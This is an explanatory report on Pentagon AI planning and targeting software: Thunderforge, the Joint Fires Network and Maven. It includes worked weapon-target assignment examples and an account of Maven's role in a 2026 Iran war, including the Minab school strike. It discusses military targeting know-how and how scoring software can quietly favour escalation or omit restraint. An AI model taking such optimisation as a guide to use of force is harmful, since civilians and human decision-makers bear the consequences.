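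Of the real uses, the games most closely resemble automated wargaming, which Thunderforge is supposed to perform. In both, a model may play the enemy, and its moves take effect inside the simulation before a person reviews them. A simulated enemy that escalates too readily could make restraint look pointless and an early strike look prudent, while one that backs down too readily would make every threat appear to work. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a wargame report from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, examines this problem through a game that set an AI-run Russia against NATO players in an Arctic conflict. The designers asked whether the AI could pursue consistent aims over several turns, combine military and other means, stay within limits on escalation, and behave in ways that experts would find realistic. Those are sensible requirements for a training opponent,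 but realism as judged by experts is a weaker standard for comparing war plans, because the experts may share the same mistaken view of Russia.

### The options that a draft leaves out

An officer who reads a draft can spot a bad plan in it but is much less likely to notice that a good one is missing. The software may never generate the good plan, may reject it as infeasible because of an outdated record, or may rank it too low for anyone to look at.

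The sequence of steps in MASH shows how a tool's design can exclude the option of leaving a target alone. The software first recommends what crews could do about a target, then ranks the weapons or other means for doing it, and then adds the support that the best matches need. Every course of action it produces is a way of acting against the target, unless the designers included inaction among the possible actions. Omitting that option may be reasonable for a crew with orders to strike, but a theater staff still has to ask whether to strike at all.

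Three plans based on different ideas give a commander more choice than 300 variations on one idea. Ohlund gave the example of a bomber that could attack from several directions, each with different risks and supporting aircraft. Software can turn that one idea into hundreds of plans that differ in route and timing, but all of them would still be bomber strikes. Doctrine requires candidate plans to be distinguishable for this reason.

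The criteria for comparison can hide an option just as well. The scores below are invented, with 5 the best.

| Option | Speed | Military effect | Low losses | Low risk of escalation | Total without escalation | Total with escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike the launch sites | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Move forces closer and wait | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Hold position and open talks | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

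The strike ranks first and talks last without the escalation column, but talks rank first when it is included. If nobody had put talks on the list, the strike would tie with moving forces closer, and the commander would be choosing between two military moves. The arithmetic would be correct in each case. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article published by Marine Corps University, makes a related point with Robert McNamara's "body count", the tally of enemy dead that the Pentagon used to measure progress in Vietnam. The tally did not capture what decided the war, and the article warns that AI may likewise exclude moral, human and contextual factors.

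Software can also add options that a human staff would have missed, because it can search far more combinations. In the example of the ship and its missile, it might find a port for reloading that the staff had not considered.

Ohlund said the aim was to give the right commander the "highest quality menu of decisions". A staff could check such a menu by writing down two or three of its own ideas before opening the draft, requiring every list to include the option of taking no military action, and having the software record which options it dropped and why. If a strike went wrong, that record would be the most useful of the three, because investigators could see whether a better option had been available. None of the public descriptions of Thunderforge, the Agent Network or DASH mentions such a record.

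## Matching weapons to targets across a theater

After a plan calls for strikes, someone still has to choose which weapon to use on each target. In a war in the western Pacific, an Army missile battery, a Navy submarine and an Air Force bomber might all be able to reach the same enemy destroyer, but each would have a different chance of sinking it and other tasks to do. The Joint Fires Network (JFN) is software that matches weapons to targets for INDOPACOM across the whole theater. Matching comes just before the order to fire, so JFN is closer to the use of force than the planning tools are.

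### The problem INDOPACOM posed

Thomas Browning, the Pentagon research official who oversaw JFN's development, traced it to a 2019 meeting of the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the senior officers who decide which capabilities the military needs. In Breaking Defense's *Who should shoot who?*, he recalled the council realizing that the command methods of 2019 would be "absolutely insufficient" for a fight in 2025. Even a commander who could see every friendly and enemy unit would have to decide who should shoot at what. Browning said it would be bad for INDOPACOM's headquarters to press a fire button 5,000 times, or for everyone to go after the same target, like children chasing a soccer ball.

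JFN began as an under-funded experiment at INDOPACOM, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Clark and Patt, in the Hudson Institute commentary *Joint Integration Emerging as the Solution for CJADC2*, explain that money was short because Pentagon offices were used to buying ships, aircraft and weapons, and nobody was responsible for software to connect the services' systems. Commands therefore built their own.

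In April 2023, Admiral John Aquilino, then INDOPACOM's commander, told the developers that they were making him "toys" when he might have a war to fight. China had publicly set a goal of being able to conquer Taiwan in 2027. DefenseScoop's *Indo-Pacific Command to test prototype of Joint Fires Network this year* (2024) reported that Aquilino told Congress the network would combine the best parts of the Army's, Navy's and Air Force's separate command projects with Assault Breaker II, a program of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA. His command also requested $122.7 million for the network in its list of needs left out of the regular fiscal year 2025 budget.

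### What goes in, what comes out and who sees it

JFN merges data from sensors on ships, aircraft and other platforms into one display of threats that commanders in different places see at the same time. The merged data can then guide weapons to targets. According to Blumenstein (2026), in the Air Force article *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network*, the network puts the tasks involved in a strike into an "object-based common data layer". In such a design, all users normally update a single shared record of each target, instead of each service keeping its own as before. According to HigherGov, a website that compiles federal budget data, the CDAO supplies this layer and also works on applications for time-sensitive targets, which may move or disappear before ordinary planning is complete.

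HigherGov's *Joint Fires Network (JFN)*, a summary of the Pentagon's fiscal year 2026 budget request, describes JFN as a tool for senior decision-makers to optimize how weapons are allocated across services and partners. Colonel Alex Constantine, who manages the program, told Blumenstein that planners at the combatant command and below would use it to plan and carry out strikes together. Both descriptions can be right, since a headquarters that allocates weapons needs the units that hold them to see the same allocation.

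Before the prototype was due, AFCEA's *Initial Joint Fires Network To Be Ready Next Month* reported that the developers also expected JFN to automate fire control functions. Fire control is the calculation that aims a weapon, such as working out where a moving ship will be when the missile arrives. Automating it does not automate the decision to shoot, but if one network both picks the weapon and computes the shot, a person has few chances left to object.

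JFN also operates as a Special Access Program, which limits information to people officials have individually approved; a top secret clearance alone is not enough. This protects details such as a new missile's range, but it also means a staff officer with a valid objection to a strike might not be allowed to see the match.

Little is public about how JFN matches weapons to targets. Breaking Defense quoted an official as saying that JFN is an attempt to apply AI to the problem of "who should shoot who?", and HigherGov's word "optimize" suggests that the software searches for the allocation with the best score. Officials have not disclosed any scoring method, the algorithm, or whether the software presents one match or several.

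### The test at Valiant Shield

INDOPACOM first tested JFN at scale in June 2024, during Valiant Shield, an exercise it holds every two years. Four months earlier, Deputy Secretary Hicks had announced that the "minimum viable capability", which included joint fires, was ready.

The fullest account comes from Rear Admiral Joaquin Martinez de Pinillos, vice commander of the Navy's 7th Fleet, in DefenseScoop's *Joint force, international partners, contractors test command and control capabilities* (2024). His main example was that when somebody said "track 1,2,3", every participant understood it to mean the same object. Separate radars can give one ship two numbers, or two ships the same number. If the Army's track 123 is a destroyer and the Navy's is a tanker, a strike requested on track 123 could sink the wrong ship. Units stayed on the systems they knew and linked those into JFN.

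The participants also shifted the lead for strikes among the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force as conditions changed. Martinez de Pinillos presented this as resilience, and it would help if an enemy destroyed a headquarters. But the person who acts on a match may then change during a battle, so the software has to track who holds the authority. The exercise included simulated engagements and a live firing, but Martinez de Pinillos could not discuss the scenarios because they were classified.

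Several companies took part. Lockheed Martin (2024) said that its planning software used live data and produced joint tasking orders, which tell units of several services what to do. The company did not say who reviewed the orders or how much the reviewers changed them. Anduril said it supplied software for "machine-to-machine tasking", in which one system passes a task directly to another. SAIC, which led the integration, claimed in *Joint Fires Network Adds to CJADC2 and All-Domain Warfighting Development* (2024) to have linked all the participants. They included the Canadian, Japanese and French navies, according to GovConExec's *SAIC Enables US Military Partners to Access Indopacom Joint Fires Network*.

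Everyone quoted on the test took part in it, oversaw it, or sold software for it. Their agreement makes it likely that the network connected and units shared tracks. None of them published how many tracks were wrong, how long a match took, or whether the matches were better than those a staff would have made by telephone.

### From prototype to lasting program

The Pentagon planned JFN in numbered versions, and the schedule slipped.

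| Version | Plan | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Ready in December 2023 | In November 2023 INDOPACOM's technical director said it was on schedule |
| 1.0 | Six sites by June 2024, then a "combat-representative" version by the end of 2024 | Tested in June 2024; GAO still described JFN as a prototype in April 2025 |
| 2.0 | Ready in 2025 | Moved to fiscal year 2026, which ended in September 2026 |

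Version 2.0 would add cloud hosting, better planning tools, an updated system for handling several levels of classification, and software that predicts where to point sensors. Browning also promised a place to develop versions 3.0, 4.0 and beyond.

Prototypes depend on research money and on the interest of the people who asked for them, so in 2024 the Pentagon put the Department of the Air Force in charge of JFN to give it a permanent home. The Air Force office that buys command-and-control systems took over on October 1, 2025. Breaking Defense's *Joint Fires Network will complete transition from R&D to acquisition program* (2025) quoted the head of that office, Major General Luke Cropsey, promising that the combatant commands would keep a say in the program and that the existing contractors would stay. A joint office in San Diego now runs the program, with staff from the Air Force, the Navy,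 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, and, to a lesser extent, the Army. Four months later Constantine was still describing the job as taking "the JFN prototype" and making it manageable and supportable on a larger scale.

HigherGov's summary lists a first JFN operations center at INDOPACOM in fiscal year 2026, with later sites planned at Cyber Command, Space Command, European Command and STRATCOM. STRATCOM is in charge of nuclear forces, but its site might carry only data on conventional strikes. The summary doesn't give the site's purpose.

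Two of the network's weaknesses will take longer to fix. HigherGov's page on DISA's share of the program lists the work on sites that must operate with poor or broken connections as running from early 2027 to mid-2028, and the work on secure sharing with coalition partners from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Aquilino had wanted JFN quickly because of the 2027 date for Taiwan. If this schedule holds, the 2027 version will lack some of the protection against jamming that it would need in a war with China.

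The research request for fiscal year 2026 was $24 million for the main program and $10 million for DISA's part. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027 to move beyond ‘fragmented’* (2026) reported that the Pentagon asked for more than $1.5 billion for fiscal year 2027 just to widen access to Maven. The 2026 request was for research and the 2027 request mostly for licenses, but the sums show that the department expects most staff to work in Maven. Officials want to bring command software together on "a single pane of glass", which will be hard to do with a tool that only specially approved people may open.

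Maven may also be taking on some of the work that JFN was meant to do with allies. UA.News' *US Command Says It Has a Common Operational Picture with Partners*, relaying a Breaking Defense story, reports that a general at INDOPACOM said in 2026 that Japanese personnel had used Maven for the first time to take part in joint strikes, presumably in exercises. DVIDS's official summary, *Valiant Shield 2026 concludes in Western Pacific* (2026), describes coordinated air, surface and undersea strikes that sank a retired US warship, but does not mention JFN. JFN may have run the strikes without publicity, and its current condition is not public.

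### The assignment problem

Operations researchers have a standard model for matching weapons to targets, the weapon-target assignment problem. JFN may use something different, but any software that optimizes the allocation of weapons has to deal with the quantities in this model. The task is to choose the numbers $x_{ij}$ so that the following sum is as small as possible:

$$\sum_j V_j \prod_i (1 - p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

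The symbols mean:

- $j$ stands for a target, and $i$ for a type of weapon.
- $V_j$ is the worth of target $j$, a number that somebody assigns.
- $p_{ij}$ is the probability that one weapon of type $i$ destroys target $j$.
- $x_{ij}$ is how many weapons of type $i$ go to target $j$. It must be a whole number, and the total for each type cannot exceed the number available.

If a weapon has a 0.6 chance of destroying a target, the target has a 0.4 chance of surviving. If two such weapons succeed or fail independently, the target's chance of surviving both is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The product sign multiplies these survival chances over all the weapons sent to one target. Multiplying the result by the target's value gives the value expected to remain, and the sum adds this up across all the targets.

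In this invented example, target T1 is worth 10, target T2 is worth 6, and there is one weapon of type A and one of type B. Weapon A succeeds against T1 with probability 0.8 and against T2 with probability 0.7. Weapon B succeeds against T1 with probability 0.6 and against T2 with probability 0.2.

| Assignment | Left of T1 | Left of T2 | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to T1, B to T2 | 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 | 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 | 6.8 |
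| A to T2, B to T1 | 10 × 0.4 = 4.0 | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 | **5.8** |
| Both to T1 | 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Both to T2 | 10.0 | 6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.44 | 11.44 |

It is better to send weapon B to T1 and save weapon A for T2, because B is nearly useless against T2. The obvious plan of sending the best weapon to the most valuable target gives a worse result.

The example also shows what Browning meant by children's soccer. Suppose the Army owns A and the Navy owns B, and neither knows the other's plan. Each weapon does more good against T1 than T2 (8 versus 4.2 for A, 6 versus 1.2 for B), so both services fire at T1 and leave a total of 6.8. Coordination lowers the total to 5.8, and the case for a theater-wide network rests on this gain. But the gain depends on the probabilities. If A's true chance against T2 is below about 0.53, sending A there no longer gives the lowest total. Test ranges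 can supply such figures, but they may be too high for a defended ship that is jamming the missile.

Matching many weapons to many targets is a hard problem. If each of 20 different weapons can go to any of 20 targets or stay unfired, there are 21²⁰ combinations, or about 3 followed by 26 zeros. Nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to find the best combination quickly in every large case, so practical software is usually designed to find a good one. Software is still clearly faster than people, as the Air Force's DASH trials showed.

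A more serious limitation is that the basic model never recommends holding fire. It assigns no value to saving a missile for later, and every extra weapon with any chance of success lowers the total it tries to minimize, so the best score always comes from using everything available. Planners have to remember to add that value themselves or limit how many weapons the software may use.

### Putting a price on escalation

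Suppose T2 is on the enemy's mainland and hitting it may widen the war. A planner can add a penalty of 2 to any assignment that strikes T2.

| Assignment | Total left | With the charge |
|---|---|---|
| A to T1, B to T2 | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| A to T2, B to T1 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Both to T1 | 6.8 | **6.8** |
| Both to T2 | 11.44 | 13.44 |

The best assignment now sends both weapons to T1 and leaves T2 alone, although the weapons, their accuracy and the worth of the targets are the same as before. Any charge above 1 produces this result, and any charge below 1 leaves the strike on the mainland in place. A small change in the charge, such as from 1.1 to 0.9, is enough here to make the software propose attacking the enemy's homeland.

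Choosing that number means judging how likely a wider war is and how bad it would be. If a strike on T2 has a 1% chance of widening the war, a charge of 2 means the wider war counts as a loss of 200, the value of 20 targets like T1. Many people would consider that far too low for a war between nuclear powers. If the wider war counted as much as 1,000 such targets, the charge would be 100, and no strike on T2 could be worthwhile in this example.

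An analyst could also get the same result by lowering T2's worth from 6 to 4.5, without mentioning escalation. A later reviewer would see a target of modest value and might raise the figure after new intelligence, not knowing that it reflected a judgment about the war as a whole.

The alternative to a charge is a constraint, a rule that software may not assign any weapon to T2. Suppose new intelligence raises T2's worth to 8. With the charge still at 2, sending A to T2 and B to T1 leaves 8.4, while sending both to T1 leaves 8.8, so the software would again favor striking the mainland even though nobody has changed their mind about escalation. A constraint would hold until somebody lifted it, so the decision to allow the strike would be visible and someone would be responsible for it. But the constraint would still bar the strike if T2 were about to launch missiles at a US base.

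A constraint therefore seems safer for limits that matter to national leaders. A change in a target's worth cannot override it, and leaders can state it in words, whereas few Presidents would know what a charge of 2 means. A charge may be good enough for smaller considerations, such as preferring not to reveal a new weapon.

Who sets the penalty for escalation matters as much as its size. If the software has no field for escalation, an engineer has in effect set the penalty to zero. A targeting officer may set it when valuing targets, a commander can set it through guidance to the staff, and the Secretary or the President can set it through rules of engagement. Who may authorize which strike is a separate matter. The October 2024 requirements for CJADC2 include managing authorities such as rules of engagement, so a constraint on escalation would fit the concept. Officials do not appear to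 have said publicly whether JFN has one, or at what level anyone can change it.

JFN could reduce the risk by showing a commander the second-ranked plan and how it differs from the first. In the example, it would briefly note that the proposed plan includes a mainland strike and that the best plan without one scores 1 point worse. The commander could then decide whether that point was worth the risk, without having to trust a penalty someone else had set for mainland strikes.

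### Counting targets

The public figures on how much this software speeds up targeting come from officials who spoke to GAO for its 2025 audit. CENTCOM told GAO that the number of targets it could identify and act on within 24 hours had grown tenfold after it adopted data-sharing and processing methods from a GIDE round. That is the clearest operational benefit attributed to the experiments. CENTCOM gave no starting figure, so the increase could be from 5 to 50 or from 100 to 1,000. The tenfold increase also refers to the command's capacity, not to the number of strikes it carried out.

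The other figures come from the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters at Fort Bragg that deploys at short notice and runs the Scarlet Dragon experiments. Its targeting team processed 55 targets a day in support of a contingency operation, and officers told GAO that this could grow to 5,000 a day with advanced AI tools. The corps also said its software updates had improved "software efficiency" by 600%, a term with no public definition.

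The figure of 55 describes work already done, while 5,000 is a hoped-for rate. Neither GAO nor the corps said what "processed" covered. Processing a target could mean confirming that it exists, judging its value, or preparing everything needed to strike it, and these take very different amounts of work. At 5,000 a day, a new target would appear about every 17 seconds around the clock, leaving little time to review each one. All these figures predate the 2026 war with Iran, in which the Pentagon used such software in a major campaign.

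None of the figures measures accuracy. At a 5% error rate, a team processing 55 targets a day would make about three mistakes, and one processing 5,000 would make 250. The faster team would need an error rate of about 0.05% to make no more mistakes than the slower one. GAO listed target identification and validation among the areas where Scarlet Dragon had produced measurable gains, but published no error rate.

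The figures do not measure effect either. A force can strike only as many targets as it has weapons for, and beyond that point a longer list helps only by offering better choices. In the example with two weapons, suppose analysts found ten more targets, each worth 3 and as easy to hit as T1. The best assignment would still send A to T2 and B to T1. If the new targets were worth 20 each, the assignment would change completely. Whether a tenfold increase matters therefore depends on what the additional targets are worth, which CENTCOM's figure does not include.

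## Use of the Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The Pentagon called the American part Operation Epic Fury and counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. The campaign is by far the largest combat use of CJADC2 software on the public record. Officials credit Maven with a part in the whole campaign, but the role they describe differs greatly between the decision to go to war, the target list that staffs had prepared, and the targeting after fighting began.

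The public figures cover only part of the conflict. LaPorta reported in *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict* that the Pentagon considers the operation to have ended on May 5. US forces resumed large-scale attacks on July 8, according to *US air defenses failed to detect Iranian drone that killed six troops*, a report by the Russian state agency TASS. There appear to be no published figures on Maven's use in those later strikes.

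### The decision to go to war

General Dan Caine, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, set out the order of events at a March 2 briefing, transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). For 30 days Secretary Hegseth had moved forces to the region, including the carrier Gerald R. Ford from the Western Hemisphere, partly to give the President "credible options". At 3:38 p.m. Washington time on Friday, February 27, CENTCOM received the President's order through Hegseth: "Operation Epic Fury is approved. No aborts. Good luck." Trump was on Air Force One at the time, according to the Washington Examiner's *How the Iran conflict was launched* (2026).

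The attack began nine hours and 37 minutes later, at 1:15 a.m. in Washington and 9:45 a.m. in Tehran. Cyber Command and Space Command moved first to disrupt Iranian communications and sensors. Navy Tomahawk missiles and more than 100 aircraft followed. Caine said US forces struck in daylight because of a "trigger event" that Israeli forces carried out with help from US intelligence.

No official has said that the President received a recommendation to attack from Maven. The tools for global integration are meant to inform choices such as moving the Ford, but Caine did not say how the Joint Staff had weighed that move. Software may have influenced the decision to attack indirectly, since a President who hears that his forces can hit 1,000 targets in a day may expect a shorter war than one who hears 300. It is not publicly known whether anyone described U.S. capacity to Trump in those terms.

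### The list prepared beforehand

The President's order, as Caine quoted it, named no targets. Caine said the operation followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against "this particular target set", and that it had destroyed hundreds of pre-planned targets in its first two days. Much of the target selection therefore took place before the President gave the order.

The fullest account of Maven's role in the war is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It draws on anonymous officials, some of them directly involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. They said staff fed potential targets into Maven after the first intelligence inputs and before the later reviews. In past conflicts, it had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, including checking how each one served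 the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes.

Other reports describe a larger role. Senior officials said Maven helped identify top-priority targets and choose the weapons for them, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarizing the Washington Post, reported that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude, suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A source told the Post that the two systems had turned weeks of battle planning into "real-time operations". This is compatible with Caine's years of planning if analysts had collected most of the sites long before and Maven sorted them in the final days.

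Nobody has shown how many first-day targets the software proposed and how many came from existing files. Officials have not said what raised a target's rank or how many recommendations staff rejected. The number of rejections would be especially useful to know, because the ranking settled much of the target selection if staff accepted nearly everything near the top of the list, but was closer to a sorting aid if they rejected half.

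### Targeting after the fighting began

Once the war started, forces could still work through the prepared list, but they also had to find missile launchers that had moved and check whether earlier strikes had succeeded. CENTCOM published running totals in fact sheets after 13, 29 and 38 days. The table combines them with figures from Caine for the first day and from the officials for the first 96 hours. Most of the totals are minimums, so the daily rates are approximate.

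| Period | Total targets by the end | New targets per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 4 | Over 2,000 | 330 |
| Days 5 to 13 | About 6,000 | 440 |
| Days 14 to 29 | Over 11,000 | 310 |
| Days 30 to 38 | Over 13,000 | 220 |

A target list prepared in advance would produce a surge like the one on the first day. If software was also finding new targets quickly, the effect should appear in the later rows, but those rows also reflect how many aircraft and missiles were available. CENTCOM counted over 11,000 combat flights in the first 29 days, about one for each target struck, so flying capacity may have limited the pace of strikes more than the supply of targets did.

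Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the operation "leveraged" Maven to strike "13,000 targets in 38 days". Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026) reported his remarks together with usage figures. Classified use rose 89% from one month to the next. Peak daily use, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that language models process), rose 4,425%, or about 45-fold, and reached roughly 20 billion at one point. These figures show heavy demand but not how much of it involved targeting, since tasks such as summarizing reports also use tokens. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the war. An AFP story carried by Al-Monitor (2026) reported that neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment on how Maven had performed.

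One of the few concrete examples is the use of AI to protect aircraft. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee in May that his people had used AI tools since the first day of the war to collect and share intelligence that helped drones and crewed aircraft avoid Iranian threats. He said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck 2026), but did not identify it as Maven.

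Such tools depend on a sensor detecting the threat. On March 1 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, about 20 minutes after an "all clear". The Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that an Army review found no radar had detected the drone, so there was no track to share, however well the Pentagon had joined its data. But some of the wounded said that commanders had received warnings about how exposed the building was, and a better network would not ensure that anyone acted on them.

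### More than 2,000 targets in 96 hours

Terrill reported that defense officials say they used Maven to "identify and bomb more than 2,000 distinct targets" within the first 96 hours. That is an average of one target every 2.9 minutes for the whole campaign. Because many people worked in parallel, the rate does not measure how long anyone spent on each target.

If 50 teams worked in parallel and spent two hours on each target, they could check 2,000 targets in 80 hours, within the four days. If the same teams had started a month earlier and worked ten hours a day, they could have spent seven and a half hours on each target. A single team working around the clock for the four days would have had 2.9 minutes per target. The published rate would be the same in all three cases, so readers cannot tell from it whether the review was careful or hasty.

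The claim also says little about Maven's contribution. The total for the whole US campaign had passed 3,000 after just under a week, according to Breaking Defense's *3,000 strikes, 43 ships hit* (2026). A total of about 2,000 after four days fits that pace, so officials seem to have credited Maven with every target struck, as Stanley later did with the 13,000. The word "identify" is doubtful too, since planners had known many of the targets for years. (The total of over 2,000 in six days in NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) is probably an older count.)

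CSIS says in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. But NDTV reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, put the attack at double the scale of the "shock and awe" strikes on Iraq in 2003. If Cooper was counting targets, the military could hit about 500 in a day long before Maven, far more than the 100 that a tenfold gain implies. The tenfold gain may still hold for some narrower measure, such as targets per analyst.

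The officials who spoke to Bloomberg provide better evidence about the time spent on targets. They said the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack shortened the period for finalizing targets and created a sense of urgency, but they did not say how many minutes were spent on each one. Their concern was a particular site that should not have been on the target list.

### The school at Minab

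On the morning of February 28, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, by Bloomberg's count. A July letter from Democratic senators, posted by Senator Schiff's office (2026), cites reports of at least 175 dead.

The school had an online presence for years and stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, a force high on CENTCOM's target list. According to an analysis in Just Security, a legal journal, workers fenced off the site sometime between 2013 and 2016, removed watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They also painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink.

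The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies much of the military's target data, still coded the building as part of the base. According to an archived New York Times story (2026) and the Just Security analysis, CENTCOM officers reportedly created the strike coordinates from that data without checking it against current images. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a Times finding that the satellite images they used were about seven years old and did not show the school. That is odd, because a commercial image from 2018 already shows the painted walls and a soccer field. The military's image may have been older or less sharp, or the label may have led the people who looked at it to see what they expected.

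Bloomberg reported that an intelligence analyst recorded changes to the Minab site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database that informs targeting. CJADC2 is supposed to prevent this failure, and here the missing link was between two American systems. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds an allegation from three sources who spoke to CNN that senior officers had disregarded repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence before the war.

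The outdated record then went into Maven with the other candidates, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Bloomberg does not say whether the software or a person using it made the recommendation. According to the officials, some CENTCOM staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why staff expected this.

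Nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine, if not mandatory. Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and CENTCOM's team went from ten to one. The officials blamed the cuts and a decision to leave the specialists out of planning. A review might have caught the error, since mapping nearby civilian buildings was part of the specialists' job, but Bloomberg cautions that it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts.

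### Software, data or people

Most public information about the cause comes from officials describing an inquiry that the Pentagon has not released. The table lists the source of each claim.

| Claim | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | Officials describing preliminary findings; weapons analysts who examined fragments | The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September |
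| The target data were out of date | Officials describing the inquiry, in several news reports | Unpublished, but the reports agree and satellite images support them |
| CENTCOM staff relied too much on Maven | Officials involved in the inquiry, speaking to Bloomberg | Unpublished; no figures on how many staff or what they skipped |
| Maven malfunctioned | No investigator, publicly | Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
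| The United States failed to verify the target | A United Nations fact-finding mission | Published, but not binding |

The UN mission reported in September that the United States had not taken every possible step to confirm that its target was a military site, a lapse that "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was a war crime, though a criminal court would require stronger proof. It reached the same conclusion about a strike the same day in Lamerd, where tungsten pellets hit a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Public accounts do not link the Lamerd strike to Maven. A White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

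Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. But after the strike Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. The check was therefore feasible, but nobody had built it before the war. The software may have worked as designed, but that is a weaker defense of the decision to put it at the center of targeting when some users thought it did something it did not.

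Old records alone don't explain much either, because a database that covers a whole country normally contains them. A simple rule, such as holding back any site that no analyst has confirmed within two years, would probably have stopped this strike. It might also have flagged hundreds of other sites days before the deadline, and commanders would then have had to strike fewer targets, delay, or override the flags. The demand for an overwhelming first day made the first two options hard to accept.

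The error at Minab is known because so many children died. A missile strike on an empty warehouse, based on an equally old record, may never lead to an inquiry, so one known case among the first 1,000 targets is weak evidence of how many others were wrong.

### The inquiry and the demands of Congress

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation of the strike in March. Cooper told Congress in May that it was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026), although the senators' letter says investigators had reportedly submitted it in April. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said on July 14 that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Pentagon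 would hold back the report until after the November elections. Late that month the Pentagon still had not explained the strike, according to 72news.ru (2026), a Russian site summarizing an article in The Atlantic.

Members of Congress have mainly asked for documents:

- In March, 120 Democrats wrote to Hegseth and asked, among other things, what role AI had played in selecting targets, according to *Pentagon investigation into Iran school strike being finalized*, a copy of an NBC News report.
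- In July, some two dozen Democratic senators asked for the complete, unredacted investigation and a concrete plan to prevent a repeat.
- Senators of both parties put a clause in the annual defense bill that would let Hegseth spend no more than 25% of his travel funds until he hands over the investigations into this and other cases of civilian harm, as the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported.
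- In November, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth, one of them over weakened protections for civilians. Mehr News (2026), an Iranian agency, cited the Associated Press for this.

Of the questions in the March letter, the one about AI bears most directly on Maven, and officials have not publicly answered it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for reform and accountability, arguing that the use of outdated intelligence showed that US forces had not taken all feasible precautions. Government inspectors general have begun joint oversight of the operation but may find it hard to assess its success in public. Nieberg and Slayton (2026), in *The Pentagon classified the mission statement for Operation Epic Fury*, reported that the Pentagon's inspector general had found the war's operational goals to be classified. Outsiders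 know how many targets US forces hit but therefore cannot compare that total with commanders' goals.

### What the Pentagon says it learned

The lessons officials have stated publicly are mostly about capacity. In May, Stanley said that whether the department's computing power could keep up with demand had replaced the adversary as his biggest fear. In September, ExecutiveGov reported, he cited the need for a better view of munitions stocks as a lesson. By November, 72news.ru reported, the Pentagon had put the cost of operations and munitions at $48 billion and had asked for another $67 billion.

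Stanley told the same audience in May that humans and machines both make mistakes when working alone, and that he wanted each to check the other. He also stressed that his office tested its algorithms diligently. He did not mention Minab. Testing an algorithm shows whether it can recognize a vehicle in an image or rank a list as intended. According to reports on the inquiry, the school's entry was processed correctly but had the wrong label, so such a test would not have caught the error.

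The Pentagon has also started using Maven to reduce civilian harm. The Intercept (2026) described an official report on such work at the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose staff the Pentagon had cut. Software could help, for instance, by comparing every proposed target with a current map of schools and hospitals, but someone would still have to keep that map up to date and have the authority to remove a target from the list.

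## How commanders and staffs act on machine recommendations

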